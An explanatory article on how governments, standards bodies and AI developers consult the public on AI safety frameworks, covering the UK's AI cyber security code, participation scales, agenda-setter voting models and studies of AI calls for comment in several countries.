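# Public and stakeholder consultation on AI safety frameworks: methods, costs and effects

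## What is consulted on, and how

Public consultation on AI safety frameworks is any organised request for outsiders' views on proposed AI rules before those rules are final. The body that asks still makes the decision, unlike in a binding vote, where the voters make it. A safety framework is a document that sets out how to identify dangerous AI capabilities, test for them and guard against them. An AI developer, a government or a standards body may write one.

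Public consultation is much older than AI. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and take public comments before the final rules take effect (Aaronson and Moreno, *Lost in Translation*, 2025). British departments follow looser guidance, the UK government's *Consultation principles* (2012, revised 2018), which commits them to consulting only on issues that are "genuinely undecided". A company that writes its own safety framework generally has no comparable duty to consult anyone.

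### Who may change which text

Developers' frameworks are corporate policies, and each company alone decides what its framework contains and when to revise it. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria. Some revisions appear to have weakened earlier commitments, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit theirs to the EU's AI Office. The code also sets criteria that a framework must meet, but companies still write their own frameworks.

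Government texts vary in how easily they can be changed. Only a legislature can amend statutes, an agency can change regulations within its statutory powers, and a department can rewrite voluntary codes and guidance whenever it chooses. The laws and duties among them, and the regulators who apply them, make up the oversight regime for AI developers.

Technical standards are detailed requirements against which engineers and auditors can check a system. Committees of experts draft them, national standards organisations approve them, and no single department or company can change one on its own. Presenting the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, Hallensleben (2025) counted about 200 experts and some 25 countries in the committee, and more than 1,000 further experts at national level. The committee puts its drafts to an "enquiry vote", which is also the public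 consultation, and then works through the comments in a stage called comment resolution.

### One consultation, step by step

A consultation on the cyber security of AI by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) shows the whole sequence, from government code to European standard. It covered only the protection of AI systems from attackers, not the wider dangers of AI.

DSIT started from guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had issued in November 2023 with the backing of agencies from 18 countries. It also commissioned a risk assessment, a review of existing research and a survey of 350 UK organisations. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* explains that officials then tested several policy options against set criteria and chose a voluntary code that would later form the basis of a global standard. DSIT had therefore settled much before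 the public saw anything. Ethics and general safety were outside the scope, and DSIT did not propose compulsory rules.

On 15 May 2024 it published a complete draft of 12 principles and gave the public 12 weeks to reply. The questionnaire had 28 closed questions and 22 open ones. A body that is less sure of its position can publish a discussion paper instead, as Australia's industry department did in 2023.

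Anyone could answer DSIT's consultation by online survey, post or email, so the respondents selected themselves. *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 replies, 68% of them from organisations. Of the individuals, 44% were security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, finds that recent writing on participation in AI takes "the public" to include everyone a system affects. As far as DSIT's figures show, few people responded as members of the public in that sense.

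Officials removed duplicates, tallied the closed questions and sorted the open answers into themes. They labelled a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of those answering a question had raised it. The open questions drew between 27 and 65 answers each, so for the question with the fewest answers, five respondents were enough. Each reply counted once, however many people it represented. Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80% backed DSIT's plan. The trade body techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its submission saw no need for a new national code, but that submission counted as only one of the 123 replies.

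DSIT published its response on 31 January 2025, 25 weeks after the call closed, compared with the norm of 12 weeks in the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*. A general election brought in a new government in July 2024, while the call was still open. The response takes the questions in order and gives the count, the themes and DSIT's decision for each.

In revising the draft, DSIT replaced the term "data controller", which has a fixed meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian". It refocused a provision that open-source developers would have struggled to meet. It added a thirteenth principle, on what happens to a model and its training data when they change hands or go out of use, and paid a contractor to write an implementation guide. It refused to cover ethics and bias or to make the requirements mandatory. It also declined to add sub-provisions, partly because, it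 said, "a majority" found the draft detailed enough. 45% said it was detailed enough, 32% said it was not and 23% said they didn't know. Even among those who said it was, the most common request was for more detail.

A voluntary code only has to be published to be adopted, and this one was published the same day. DSIT then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), where it went through a second round of review. The AI Standards Hub traces the resulting standard, EN 304 223, back to the British code. National standards organisations formally reviewed and approved the standard, according to the digital policy project CADE. The Slovenian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), for instance, shows that a public enquiry closed on 30 November 2025. ETSI (2026) announced the finished standard on 14 January, twenty months after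 DSIT published its first draft of the code.

### The methods and what they ask of people

DSIT consulted mainly through a call for comment, a published invitation to anyone to send written views by a deadline. Participants have to hear of the call, read the material and write an answer without help, which can be a lot to ask. In a 2024 call on AI models whose parameters anyone can download, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few.

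In an expert review, the drafting body picks a smaller group of specialists to look for errors and gaps. They take part because of their knowledge, not as representatives of anyone else. DSIT did something similar when it held workshops with the National Cyber Security Centre to check that its revised code addressed the risks respondents had raised.

Working groups take more time because members meet repeatedly to discuss drafts. Members also hear one another's objections, which people who send written comments usually do not. The EU used such groups for its Code of Practice.

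In an opinion survey, respondents spend a few minutes answering fixed questions. Because the surveyor chooses the sample, a well-drawn survey can represent the views of a whole population, unlike a set of submissions. But respondents may never have thought about the subject, and they have little chance to raise a point that the questionnaire leaves out.

On online platforms such as Polis, participants write short statements and vote on those of others. The software groups people by their voting patterns and finds statements that different groups support. Anthropic used this method in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which it trained a language model on principles that members of the public had helped to write.

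A deliberative panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who receive a briefing, discuss a question and then give a judgement. This can take several days. The result is the considered view of a few dozen or a few hundred people, which may differ from current public opinion.

Votes reach the most people but allow the least nuance, because voters can only accept or reject a finished text. A vote can be binding or merely advisory for the body that calls it. If it has a turnout threshold, the result is binding only when a set share of eligible voters take part, and is otherwise advisory. Until 2012, for example, Facebook put its site policies to a vote of its users and promised to be bound by the result only if 30% of them voted. In some places citizens can also start the process with an initiative, a proposed law that they place on the ballot by collecting signatures.

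### The participation spectrum

Practitioners commonly classify these exercises on a five-step scale that the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) launched in 1998. Each step up the scale gives the public more influence on the decision, and every step carries a promise from the organiser. The table paraphrases the promises from the association's sheet, IAP2 (2022).

| Level | The organiser's promise | An example from AI |
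|---|---|---|
| Inform | We will keep you informed | A developer posts its safety framework on its website |
| Consult | We will listen, acknowledge your concerns and tell you how your input influenced the decision | DSIT's call for views |
| Involve | Your concerns will show directly in the options we develop | The working groups on the EU Code of Practice |
| Collaborate | We will build your advice into the decision as far as possible | The CEN-CENELEC committee, whose outside experts draft the standards |
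| Empower | We will carry out what you decide | California's Proposition 24 of 2020, a privacy law passed by voters that also calls for rules on automated decisions |

A method has no fixed place on this scale, because its level depends on what the organiser undertook to do with the result. An older version of IAP2's spectrum lists focus groups under "consult". *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), which proposes a way of assessing AI projects, places them higher, at "partner", and puts citizens' juries at the very top. But if a jury's sponsor is free to ignore its verdict, the jury has decided nothing, and by IAP2's wording it belongs at "consult" or "involve". The same is true of an advisory vote, even one that looks like a referendum.

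Whether the bottom step, "inform", belongs on the IAP2 spectrum is in dispute. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* cautions that "inform" gives nobody an opportunity to take part. In late July 2026, a working group sent IAP2 a revision that would drop it as a level and rename the other four. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who contributed to the proposals, described them as awaiting approval.

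For AI, the most important part of IAP2's spectrum is between "consult" and "involve". Aaronson and Moreno added two steps there, "acknowledge" and "responsive", and judged that calls for comment in the United States, Colombia and Australia had reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive". IAP2's promise at "consult" includes telling people how their input influenced the decision, so on a strict reading, a government that only thanks its respondents has not reached even that level.

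Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder is a harsher scheme, which ranks participation by how much power it gives participants. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies it to AI and finds that user surveys and one-off consultations often stay in the "tokenistic" middle, because participants gain no enforceable influence. The ladder is a fair description of who holds power but a weaker guide to whether a consultation is useful. The respondents who spotted DSIT's misuse of "data controller" had no power over the code, but the term was still removed.

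### Four meanings of "effect"

When people say that a consultation worked, they may mean any of four things.

People who say a consultation had an effect may mean that the text changed, which anyone can check by comparing the draft with the final version. Or they may mean that the text improved, which requires a measure other than the number of edits. For developers' frameworks, one could score the versions before and after a consultation on the 65 criteria of Stelling and colleagues, on which such frameworks scored between 8% and 34%.

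A third meaning is that people accept the rules more readily. Surveys can measure this, and the starting point is low. OECD figures cited by Aaronson and Moreno show that, on average, only 32% of people in OECD countries think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The fourth meaning is compliance, or developers following the text. Approval at the drafting stage is weak evidence of compliance. Most of DSIT's respondents liked its voluntary code, but 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs expected financial or other consequences from following it, and very few supplied figures.

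Consultation can affect a framework's text, its quality and how willingly people accept it, but these effects don't always occur together and can even conflict. For example, regulated firms may use a consultation to shape a rule to their own advantage, which critics call capture. The firms will then gladly comply with the changed rule, even though it is worse. A panel might also make people more willing to accept a framework without changing its text.

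### Change after a consultation and change because of it

Responsiveness is the degree to which a final text changes because of the views received, rather than merely mentioning them. It is hard to measure because comparing two drafts shows what changed but not why, and the drafting body's own account may not help much. For example, the OECD ran a one-month consultation in 2021 on a scheme for classifying AI systems. Its page of *Comments received on the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* credits the feedback with "significant revisions and improvements" but does not identify them.

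DSIT was far more specific, but it still attributed its thirteenth principle to a combination of the feedback, a Council of Europe declaration that the UK supported, and a wish to align with other international efforts. End of life, the subject of that principle, was one of the "less commonly cited" themes in the responses. Mandatory requirements, which those who disagreed with DSIT's approach frequently requested, were not adopted. The number of requests evidently did not decide what DSIT changed. A few respondents may have made a good argument for the principle, or DSIT might have added it anyway to align with its partners.

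A draft may also change after a consultation for other reasons. Officials may have second thoughts, firms may lobby in private meetings, or an election may bring in new ministers. A drafter might even include a harsh clause in order to be seen giving it up. Consultation can also have an effect without changing the published draft. Officials who know they must publish a draft may first remove the provisions they expect people to attack, and supportive comments may save a clause that a minister wanted to cut.

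The ideal test of a consultation's effect would compare the final text with what the same officials would have written without consulting anyone, but that text does not exist. Researchers have to rely on weaker evidence: a comment that asks for a particular change, a revision that closely matches it, a stated reason, and no rival explanation. DSIT's provision on open-source models comes close to meeting all four criteria. The evidence for "data custodian" is less clear because, although there was a specific complaint and a specific remedy, DSIT had also consulted the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, about the wording. The regulator might have raised the same objection if no one else had.

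## Theory: why consult, and when rejection makes things worse

Nobody can observe the framework officials would have written without consultation, but theory can suggest how it might have differed. There are three common reasons to expect consultation to help. Outsiders may know things that the drafters don't, their replies may reveal which rules people would accept, and people may tolerate a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. Consultation may also bias the framework, mainly because a few firms that stand to lose a lot can organise more easily than a large public whose members would each gain only a little. Most of this theory comes from economists and lawyers who study American rulemaking and referendums, so applying it to AI takes some care.

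### Information, and too much of it

Anyone drafting an AI safety framework has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, which tests would detect them and how much testing is worth paying for. Developers, security researchers and customers each know part of the answer. In US financial regulation, at least, comments mostly supply this kind of information. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* analyzes hand-coded comments from firms and interest groups on high-stakes rules. The vast majority were purely informational, and very few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. But an informational comment can still be one-sided. For example, a firm may describe the cost of a test accurately but leave out what the test would detect.

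Comments can also inform officials about what different groups want. *Formalizing the Theory*, part of a dissertation on US rulemaking, sets out a model by Libgober (2018) in which a policymaker's satisfaction with a final rule x is

u(x) = α₀x² + Σ αᵢuᵢ(x)

The first term is the policymaker's own view of the rule. In the second, uᵢ is how much potential commenter i likes the rule, and αᵢ is how much the policymaker cares about that commenter. A consultation can correct the policymaker's mistaken belief about uᵢ, but if a group's αᵢ is zero, learning what the group wants won't change the policymaker's decision.

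The value of information also depends on when an agency receives it. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies generally need outside information most, and are most open to alternatives, before they publish a draft. Agencies usually call for comment after that. DSIT, for example, had already chosen a voluntary code when it asked for views.

The strongest objection to the information argument is that more information can make decisions worse. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how this happens in American environmental regulation. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives, and participants have no duty to keep their submissions short or clear. Well-funded groups therefore send in long technical comments, followed by memoranda, meetings and petitions. Groups with less money can't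 keep up with the growing record and drop out, and the agency loses the critics who might have told it which material to ignore. Wagner calls this "information capture", and it can happen without corrupt officials or any intention to manipulate them.

Technical subjects, including AI safety frameworks, are the most vulnerable. But part of the pressure Wagner describes comes from American courts, which give agencies a reason to build an enormous record. A department writing a voluntary code has less to fear from a lawsuit, and DSIT had only 123 replies to read. Using a formal model of US rulemaking, Gailmard and Patty (2016), in *Participation, process and policy*, found that review by courts can lead to better-informed policy, but that participation can bias policy towards groups with access.

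### Fairness, real and staged

A developer that argues against a testing rule and loses may still comply willingly if it had a proper hearing, and a campaigner who wanted a stricter rule may accept the outcome for the same reason. Researchers can test this claim by experiment. If it holds, a consultation could be worthwhile even when it produces no new facts and leaves the text unchanged.

However, an organiser can make a consultation look fairer than it is. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites a 2007 paper by Shapiro on how agencies may "over-propose" so that they can appear responsive when the public objects. Agencies may also look for comments that would not change the core of the rule and make a show of accepting them.

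Staging may backfire if people notice it. Even an honest consultation can disappoint respondents who think of their comment as a vote, because the organiser may have good reasons to set aside the most common view. Mass campaigns make this harder to manage. *Mass, Computer Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for ACUS, the US government's adviser on administrative procedure, warns that such comments can hide useful information and make a rule seem less legitimate to the public.

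### Olson's argument about who turns up

In 1965 the American economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $20 million each and benefit 50 million people by $4 each. The total benefit is $200 million and the total cost $100 million, so the rule is worth having. If a detailed technical submission costs $100,000, any of the five developers would pay for one even if the other four contributed nothing. No member of the public would give up a working day to protect $4, and everyone can hope that somebody else will do it. The consultation would then receive detailed evidence about the rule's costs and very little about its larger benefits.

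These figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar to scholars of American rulemaking. In *Representative Rulemaking*, Rossi and Stack (2023) call it well established that regulated parties often dominate participation on the substance of a proposal. AI safety may be an extreme case, since some of the people a framework protects are not yet born and can't respond to a consultation.

The best evidence against Olson's argument is that diffuse interests do organise, sometimes on a large scale. According to *Public Pressure*, a study of comment campaigns in US rulemaking, public interest organisations mobilised most comments, far more than narrow private interests and fake grassroots campaigns did. But 100 organisations mobilised over 80% of all comments, concentrating on a small share of policies. So a few large groups can overcome Olson's problem on the issues they choose, while most other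 rules get little public attention.

Regulated firms can provide most of the substantive input even when public interest groups send most of the comments. A campaign can deliver 100,000 identical letters with nothing on how to test a model. Because details matter so much in a technical framework, Olson's bias could easily persist despite a large campaign.

### The agenda-setter model

Learning what people will accept matters most when someone can refuse the proposal. A governor can veto a bill, national standards organisations can vote down a draft standard, and voters can reject an initiative. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models what happens when a single body controls what goes to a vote.

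Standard models predict that when rival proposals compete freely, the winner is the one favoured by the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Romer and Rosenthal instead modelled a vote in which only one body, the agenda setter, can make a proposal, and voters must accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get the fallback, which the law fixes in advance and the setter can't change.

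In a simple version, policies lie on a line. A voter with ideal point m accepts proposal x over fallback q when

|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

The voter accepts any proposal at least as close to her ideal, m, as the fallback, q, is. If q is below m, the highest proposal she will accept is 2m − q. A setter who wants the strictest possible rule will propose that, leaving the voter no better off than if she had rejected it. Romer and Rosenthal's own model is more general, and its decisive voter is not always the median. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) uses the distance rule, which assumes that a rule one step too strict is as bad for the voter as one a step too lax.

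The main result is that a worse fallback makes the setter stronger. When q falls by one step, the strictest acceptable proposal rises by one step. Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the larger the replacement voters will approve, even though the old bridge's condition shouldn't affect the best size for the new one. If the fallback is at or above the median ideal, the setter cannot gain from a vote.

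Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test the model on school budgets in Oregon. A district there could spend up to a legal limit without asking its voters, and that limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Where the limit was low, sometimes zero, voters who rejected a budget faced drastic cuts. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that those districts would spend more than similar districts with a high limit.

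They also warned that laws which reset programmes to zero unless Congress renews them might strengthen the agencies those laws are meant to restrain. An AI law that expires after five years could have a similar effect, because if most legislators dread having no law at all, whoever drafts the replacement can ask for a lot.

### A worked example

On a scale of strictness, 0 means no obligations and the current rules are at q = 2. The median voter prefers 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the proposer wants the strictest rule it can get. These numbers and all others in the rest of this section are illustrative.

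A median voter at 4 accepts anything from 2 to 6, and one at 6 accepts anything from 2 to 10. The proposer can offer 6, which either voter would accept, or risk offering 10, which only the voter at 6 would accept.

| What the proposer does | Result if the median is 4 | Result if the median is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Proposes 10 | 2 (rejected) | 10 | 6 |
| Learns the median first, then proposes 6 or 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
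| Proposes 10, and rejection unexpectedly lowers the fallback to 0 | 0 (rejected) | 10 | 5 |

Learning the median first raises the average from 6 to 8, so it is worth 2. A consultation that identified the right median three times in four would be worth only 1. Consultation would also be worth less to a proposer who was already fairly sure of the median. If the chance of a median at 6 were 90%, perfect knowledge would add 0.4.

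Skewed replies can cancel the gain. If industry dominates the consultation and the replies always point to 4, a proposer that believes them will propose 6 every time. If campaigners dominate and the replies always point to 6, it will propose 10 and lose half the votes.

The strongest objection to consulting people to find out what they will accept is that even a perfectly representative group may not answer honestly. Suppose the current rules are at 2 on a scale and the median voter's ideal is 6. If she says 6, the proposer asks for 10, which is as far from her ideal as the current rules are. If she says 4, the proposer asks for 6, which is what she wants. She should therefore say 4, and a proposer who understands this will learn nothing from her answer. A developer has the same incentive to mislead when a regulator asks how strict a rule it could accept.

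*Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) analyses this problem in a game where the person with the veto speaks first. From what she says, the proposer can learn at most which of two broad groups her preferences fall into. It then offers either its favourite policy or a compromise. She never vetoes the favourite policy but sometimes vetoes the compromise, because the proposer can learn from her complaints that it should compromise but not by how much.

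The voter has reason to hide her views because the proposer would use them against her. If the proposer would otherwise have made the safe proposal of 6, it gains from learning the median only by pushing a voter at 6 up to 10. She could safely tell the truth to a proposer that only wanted to match the median. An anonymous survey also reduces the temptation to misreport, since one respondent among thousands can hardly affect the proposal. A call for comment gives large, identifiable organisations much more reason to exaggerate.

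### When rejection moves the fallback

A bad fallback helps the proposer only when voters foresee it. In the last row of the table, the gamble does worse because rejection lowers the fallback from 2 to 0 and nobody expected this. If the voters had known that rejection meant 0, the median voter would have accepted anything up to 8 or 12, depending on her ideal, so the proposer could have asked for 8 and been certain to get it.

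Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixes the fallback, but a real rejection can move it. There are at least three ways in which it can leave things worse than the old status quo:

- **A lost mandate.** Opponents can cite the defeat against later proposals, including milder ones. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, modelled bargaining in front of an audience, where offers and refusals also influence what voters think of the two sides. A legislature might even send a president a bill it expects him to veto, to make him look extreme. The proposal's supporters would then have a defeat to explain, although nobody had tried to pass it.
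- **Delay while risks grow.** The same rules protect people less well if AI systems become more capable while everyone waits for a new draft. On paper the fallback is still 2, but it is worth less than before.
- **A weaker rival text.** Once a proposal fails, somebody else may get to write the next one. A national law that overrides stricter local rules could leave developers with fewer duties than they had before. Even a slight improvement on the old rules can do harm if legislators then consider the subject closed for years.

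Rejection can also improve the fallback by leading to a better second draft. If 10 fails in the worked example, the proposer learns that the median is at 4 and can return with 6. The gamble then averages 8, minus the loss from delay. Second attempts sometimes succeed. California enacted a different AI safety law a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, and Swiss voters narrowly approved an electronic identity scheme after rejecting an earlier one.

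### When a vote is worth the risk

A body that can choose whether to hold a vote has to compare the possible outcomes. Let A be the value of approval, R the value of rejection, S the value of proceeding without a vote and C the cost of the vote. S is usually below A because a rule that voters have approved is harder to attack or repeal. If the chance of approval is p, holding the vote is worth pA + (1 − p)R − C. Setting this equal to S gives the break-even chance of approval:

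p* = (S + C − R)/(A − R)

With A = 10, S = 4 and C = 0.5, the break-even chance is 0.31 if R = 2 and 0.54 if R = −2. A proposer that thinks it has an even chance of winning should therefore hold the vote if a defeat would restore the old status quo, worth 2, but proceed without one if a defeat would leave things at −2. A proposer that assumes a lost vote only wastes time will hold some votes it should have avoided.

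At the other extreme, if a defeat reliably led to a second draft worth more than 4.5, the vote would be worth holding no matter how small the chance of approval. That seems unlikely in practice, but it shows that the decision to hold a vote depends heavily on R, the hardest quantity to estimate in advance.

The formula can also value consultation before a vote. Raising the chance of approval by ten percentage points is worth a tenth of A − R, which is 0.8 if R = 2 and 1.2 if R = −2. Once a body has committed to a vote, consulting first is worth more when defeat would be worse. If the law requires a vote, "proceeding without a vote" may mean dropping the proposal, and S is then the value of leaving things as they are.

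### Where the model fails

The agenda-setter model assumes one proposal on one scale, a single vote and voters who know what they want. Relaxing these assumptions can greatly change the results.

A proposer could offer voters several options at once, such as 4 and 8 in the worked example. A median voter at 4 would choose 4. One at 6 would be equally happy with either, and if she chose 8, the average would be 6 again, with no risk of rejection. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, shows that letting the voter choose from a range of policies can be the proposer's best strategy, particularly when a veto is a serious danger. DSIT compared several policy options internally but published a complete draft of only one.

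A real framework also has several parts, including capability thresholds, tests, audits and penalties, and a drafter can trade one off against another. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who makes a series of proposals, each designed to beat whatever the previous vote left in place. When policies vary in enough ways, the setter ends up with its favourite outcome regardless of the original fallback, even though the voters see the strategy coming. If that is right, the power to keep making proposals can matter more than the fallback. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) reaches a less alarming conclusion about legislatures that can reopen an approved policy. There, the members who can't make proposals limit the setter's power by protecting one another's benefits.

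Repeated votes cause problems even on a single scale. The improvement in the second draft described above depends on voters taking each proposal at face value. A patient voter at 6 who expects a softer draft will reject 10 and wait for it. The rejection then no longer shows that the median is at 4, and the average falls back to 6. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a sequence of elections, and Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, added voters who anticipate the second proposal.

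But proposers don't always have to soften their drafts. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) found that a proposer can sometimes start with a modest text that only lenient voters would accept. If the voters reject it, the proposer can infer that they want something stricter and propose that. The chance to try again can leave the proposer better or worse off than a single take-it-or-leave-it vote, depending on what each side expects of the other.

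Finally, voters may not know their own ideal point, especially on a technical subject, and may learn it during the campaign. Suppose the median voter thinks 4 and 6 are equally likely to be best for her. She will accept a rule at 8, because on average it is exactly as far from her ideal as the current rules at 2. The proposer gets 8 for certain by telling her nothing, and would also average 8 if both of them knew the truth. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that a proposer with no taste for risk does best by providing no information when the voter certainly wants to move in the proposer's direction. When she might want to move the other way, the proposer can gain by revealing a little.

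A voter may also be unable to judge the proposal. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to cases where some policies may not work and the person with the veto may be unable to evaluate them. Many people consulted on an AI safety framework are in that position. They may know how much protection they want but not whether a given capability threshold would provide it.

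## Government calls for comment compared with the policies that followed

If officials mainly lack information, technical comments should change the final policy more than popular ones do. If Olson was right about who organises, those changes should mostly suit business. Researchers can look for both patterns by comparing the submissions to a consultation with the policy that followed. They have done this for ordinary American regulations for decades, but only a handful of times for AI policy.

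### The baseline from ordinary American rules

US agencies usually publish a draft rule, the comments and the final rule, so a researcher can check whether the rule changed in the direction a commenter wanted. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in 2006 for over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

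According to the literature review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage. Influence is also not the same as capture. If a final rule is closer than the draft to what business wanted, the rule may have become worse, or the agency may have corrected a mistake about costs.

Steven Balla and colleagues examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns that targeted Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules between 2012 and 2016. Tran and colleagues interpret the research as showing that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. This is consistent with a survey they cite of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

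In a newer study in the same review, Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because they want a record they can defend in court. An official response that names dozens of commenters is therefore weak evidence that any of them changed the rule.

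### Who writes in about AI, and what they send

Tran and colleagues studied the comments that agencies receive, but not what agencies do with them. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, each of which had led to some government response. They dropped very short comments (mostly from individuals), duplicates and attachments, then counted every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

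Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Wagner's theory of information capture suggests the opposite, that firms would overwhelm the agency with technical literature.

But citations are a poor measure of what firms know. A developer that describes what a test costs, or how often its own model fails one, has no article to cite. Companies may also leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did. Looking only at companies' own comments therefore understates how well documented the industry's case is.

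The short comments that Tran and colleagues set aside contain most of the general public's views. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked how to hold AI developers accountable, and Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* sorted the roughly 1,450 replies. Imbue is an AI company that submitted a comment itself, so its opinions on the policy proposals warrant some caution, but it published its data.

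Individuals wrote mostly about harms, such as lost jobs, copyright infringement, bias, deepfakes and AI that manipulates people. Companies wrote about the design of regulation. Twenty used the phrase "risk-based", and of these, only Imbue opposed the idea. Many companies proposed audits or transparency reports without saying which harm these would prevent. Officials need to hear about both harms and remedies, but they can copy only the remedies directly into a policy.

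The table sets Imbue's counts beside those that Aaronson and Moreno made for three other calls.

| Respondents | US, AI accountability (2023) | US, open model weights (2024) | Australia, responsible AI (2023) | Colombia, AI roadmap (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,262 | 241 | 161 | 1 |
| Companies | 52 | 30 | 106 | 18 |
| Trade associations | 31 | 9 | 30 | counted with companies |
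| Universities and think tanks | 27 | 25 | 66 | 42 |
| Non-profits | 76 | 17 | 65 | 3 |
| Government and other | 2 | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | 1,450 | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Australia received 510 submissions and published 447 of them. The Australian figures here come from Aaronson and Moreno's tables, which do not always match their text.

The row for individuals is less reliable than it looks. Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so nearly all of them are counted under a workplace rather than as individuals. In Australia, Aaronson and Moreno classed 36% of the published submissions as coming from individuals, whereas the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reports that about 20% came from people writing in a personal capacity. Including the unpublished submissions doesn't explain the gap, because the 161 individuals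 in the published set would still be 32% of all 510 submissions. The department may not have counted academics or consultants who wrote under their own names as individuals.

### Three governments, five questions

Aaronson and Moreno asked the same five questions about the calls for comment in the United States, Australia and Colombia: how and when the government asked for comments, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They chose these countries partly because all three published the comments, so their sample probably leans towards more open governments.

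In the United States, NTIA announced its call for comment on open model weights in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register. Aaronson and Moreno found little evidence of other outreach. On 21 March 2024, six days before the consultation closed, the head of the agency said publicly that it had "listened to concerns" from the consultation. NTIA's July report mentioned the call for comment but didn't explain how the comments had influenced the report.

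Colombia's science ministry moved much faster. It released a draft AI roadmap on 27 January 2024, opened a call for comment on 29 January, closed it on 6 February and published the final roadmap on 12 February. The announcement of the call did not include the draft, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry said that citizens' feedback had improved the text, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked for details in 2025, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones.

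Australia ran the most extensive consultation. Its industry department published a discussion paper on 1 June 2023, took submissions for two months and held 12 events with 549 participants, more than the number who sent submissions. Five months after the call closed, it published a response that summarised what people had said and what the government would do. The response answered some submissions individually, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. The report of a Royal Commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, came out during the consultation and may have made Australians more willing to respond.

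Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless rated Australia no higher than the other two and concluded that policymakers "are not really listening". They recommend that governments advertise their calls widely, write background material for beginners, hold regular online town halls and show people what happened to their comments.

### Were the officials really not listening?

The evidence is best for Colombia, because both a draft and a final text exist and the ministry never identified any change. Officials could read 73 replies in six days, but they would struggle to reconsider a national roadmap in that time. However, Aaronson and Moreno don't report a line-by-line comparison, so they may have missed small changes.

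For the United States, Aaronson and Moreno's method mainly tests whether officials explained how they used the comments. NTIA's report advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them. Aaronson and Moreno note that anonymous commenters had argued strongly for open-source AI, so many people got roughly the policy they wanted, though NTIA might have decided the same without their comments. Aaronson and Moreno would have given the same rating if NTIA had recommended a ban.

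They also describe the American respondents as insiders, but nobody can say how many were, because 74% of the comments came from individuals and a third of those individuals were anonymous.

The Australian Government asked in a discussion paper whether the country's rules were adequate for AI. According to the government, almost all submissions wanted it to act on the harms of AI, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while academics and consumer groups were more likely to want a new AI law. The government concluded that the existing rules were probably inadequate, and said it had heard this from the consultation.

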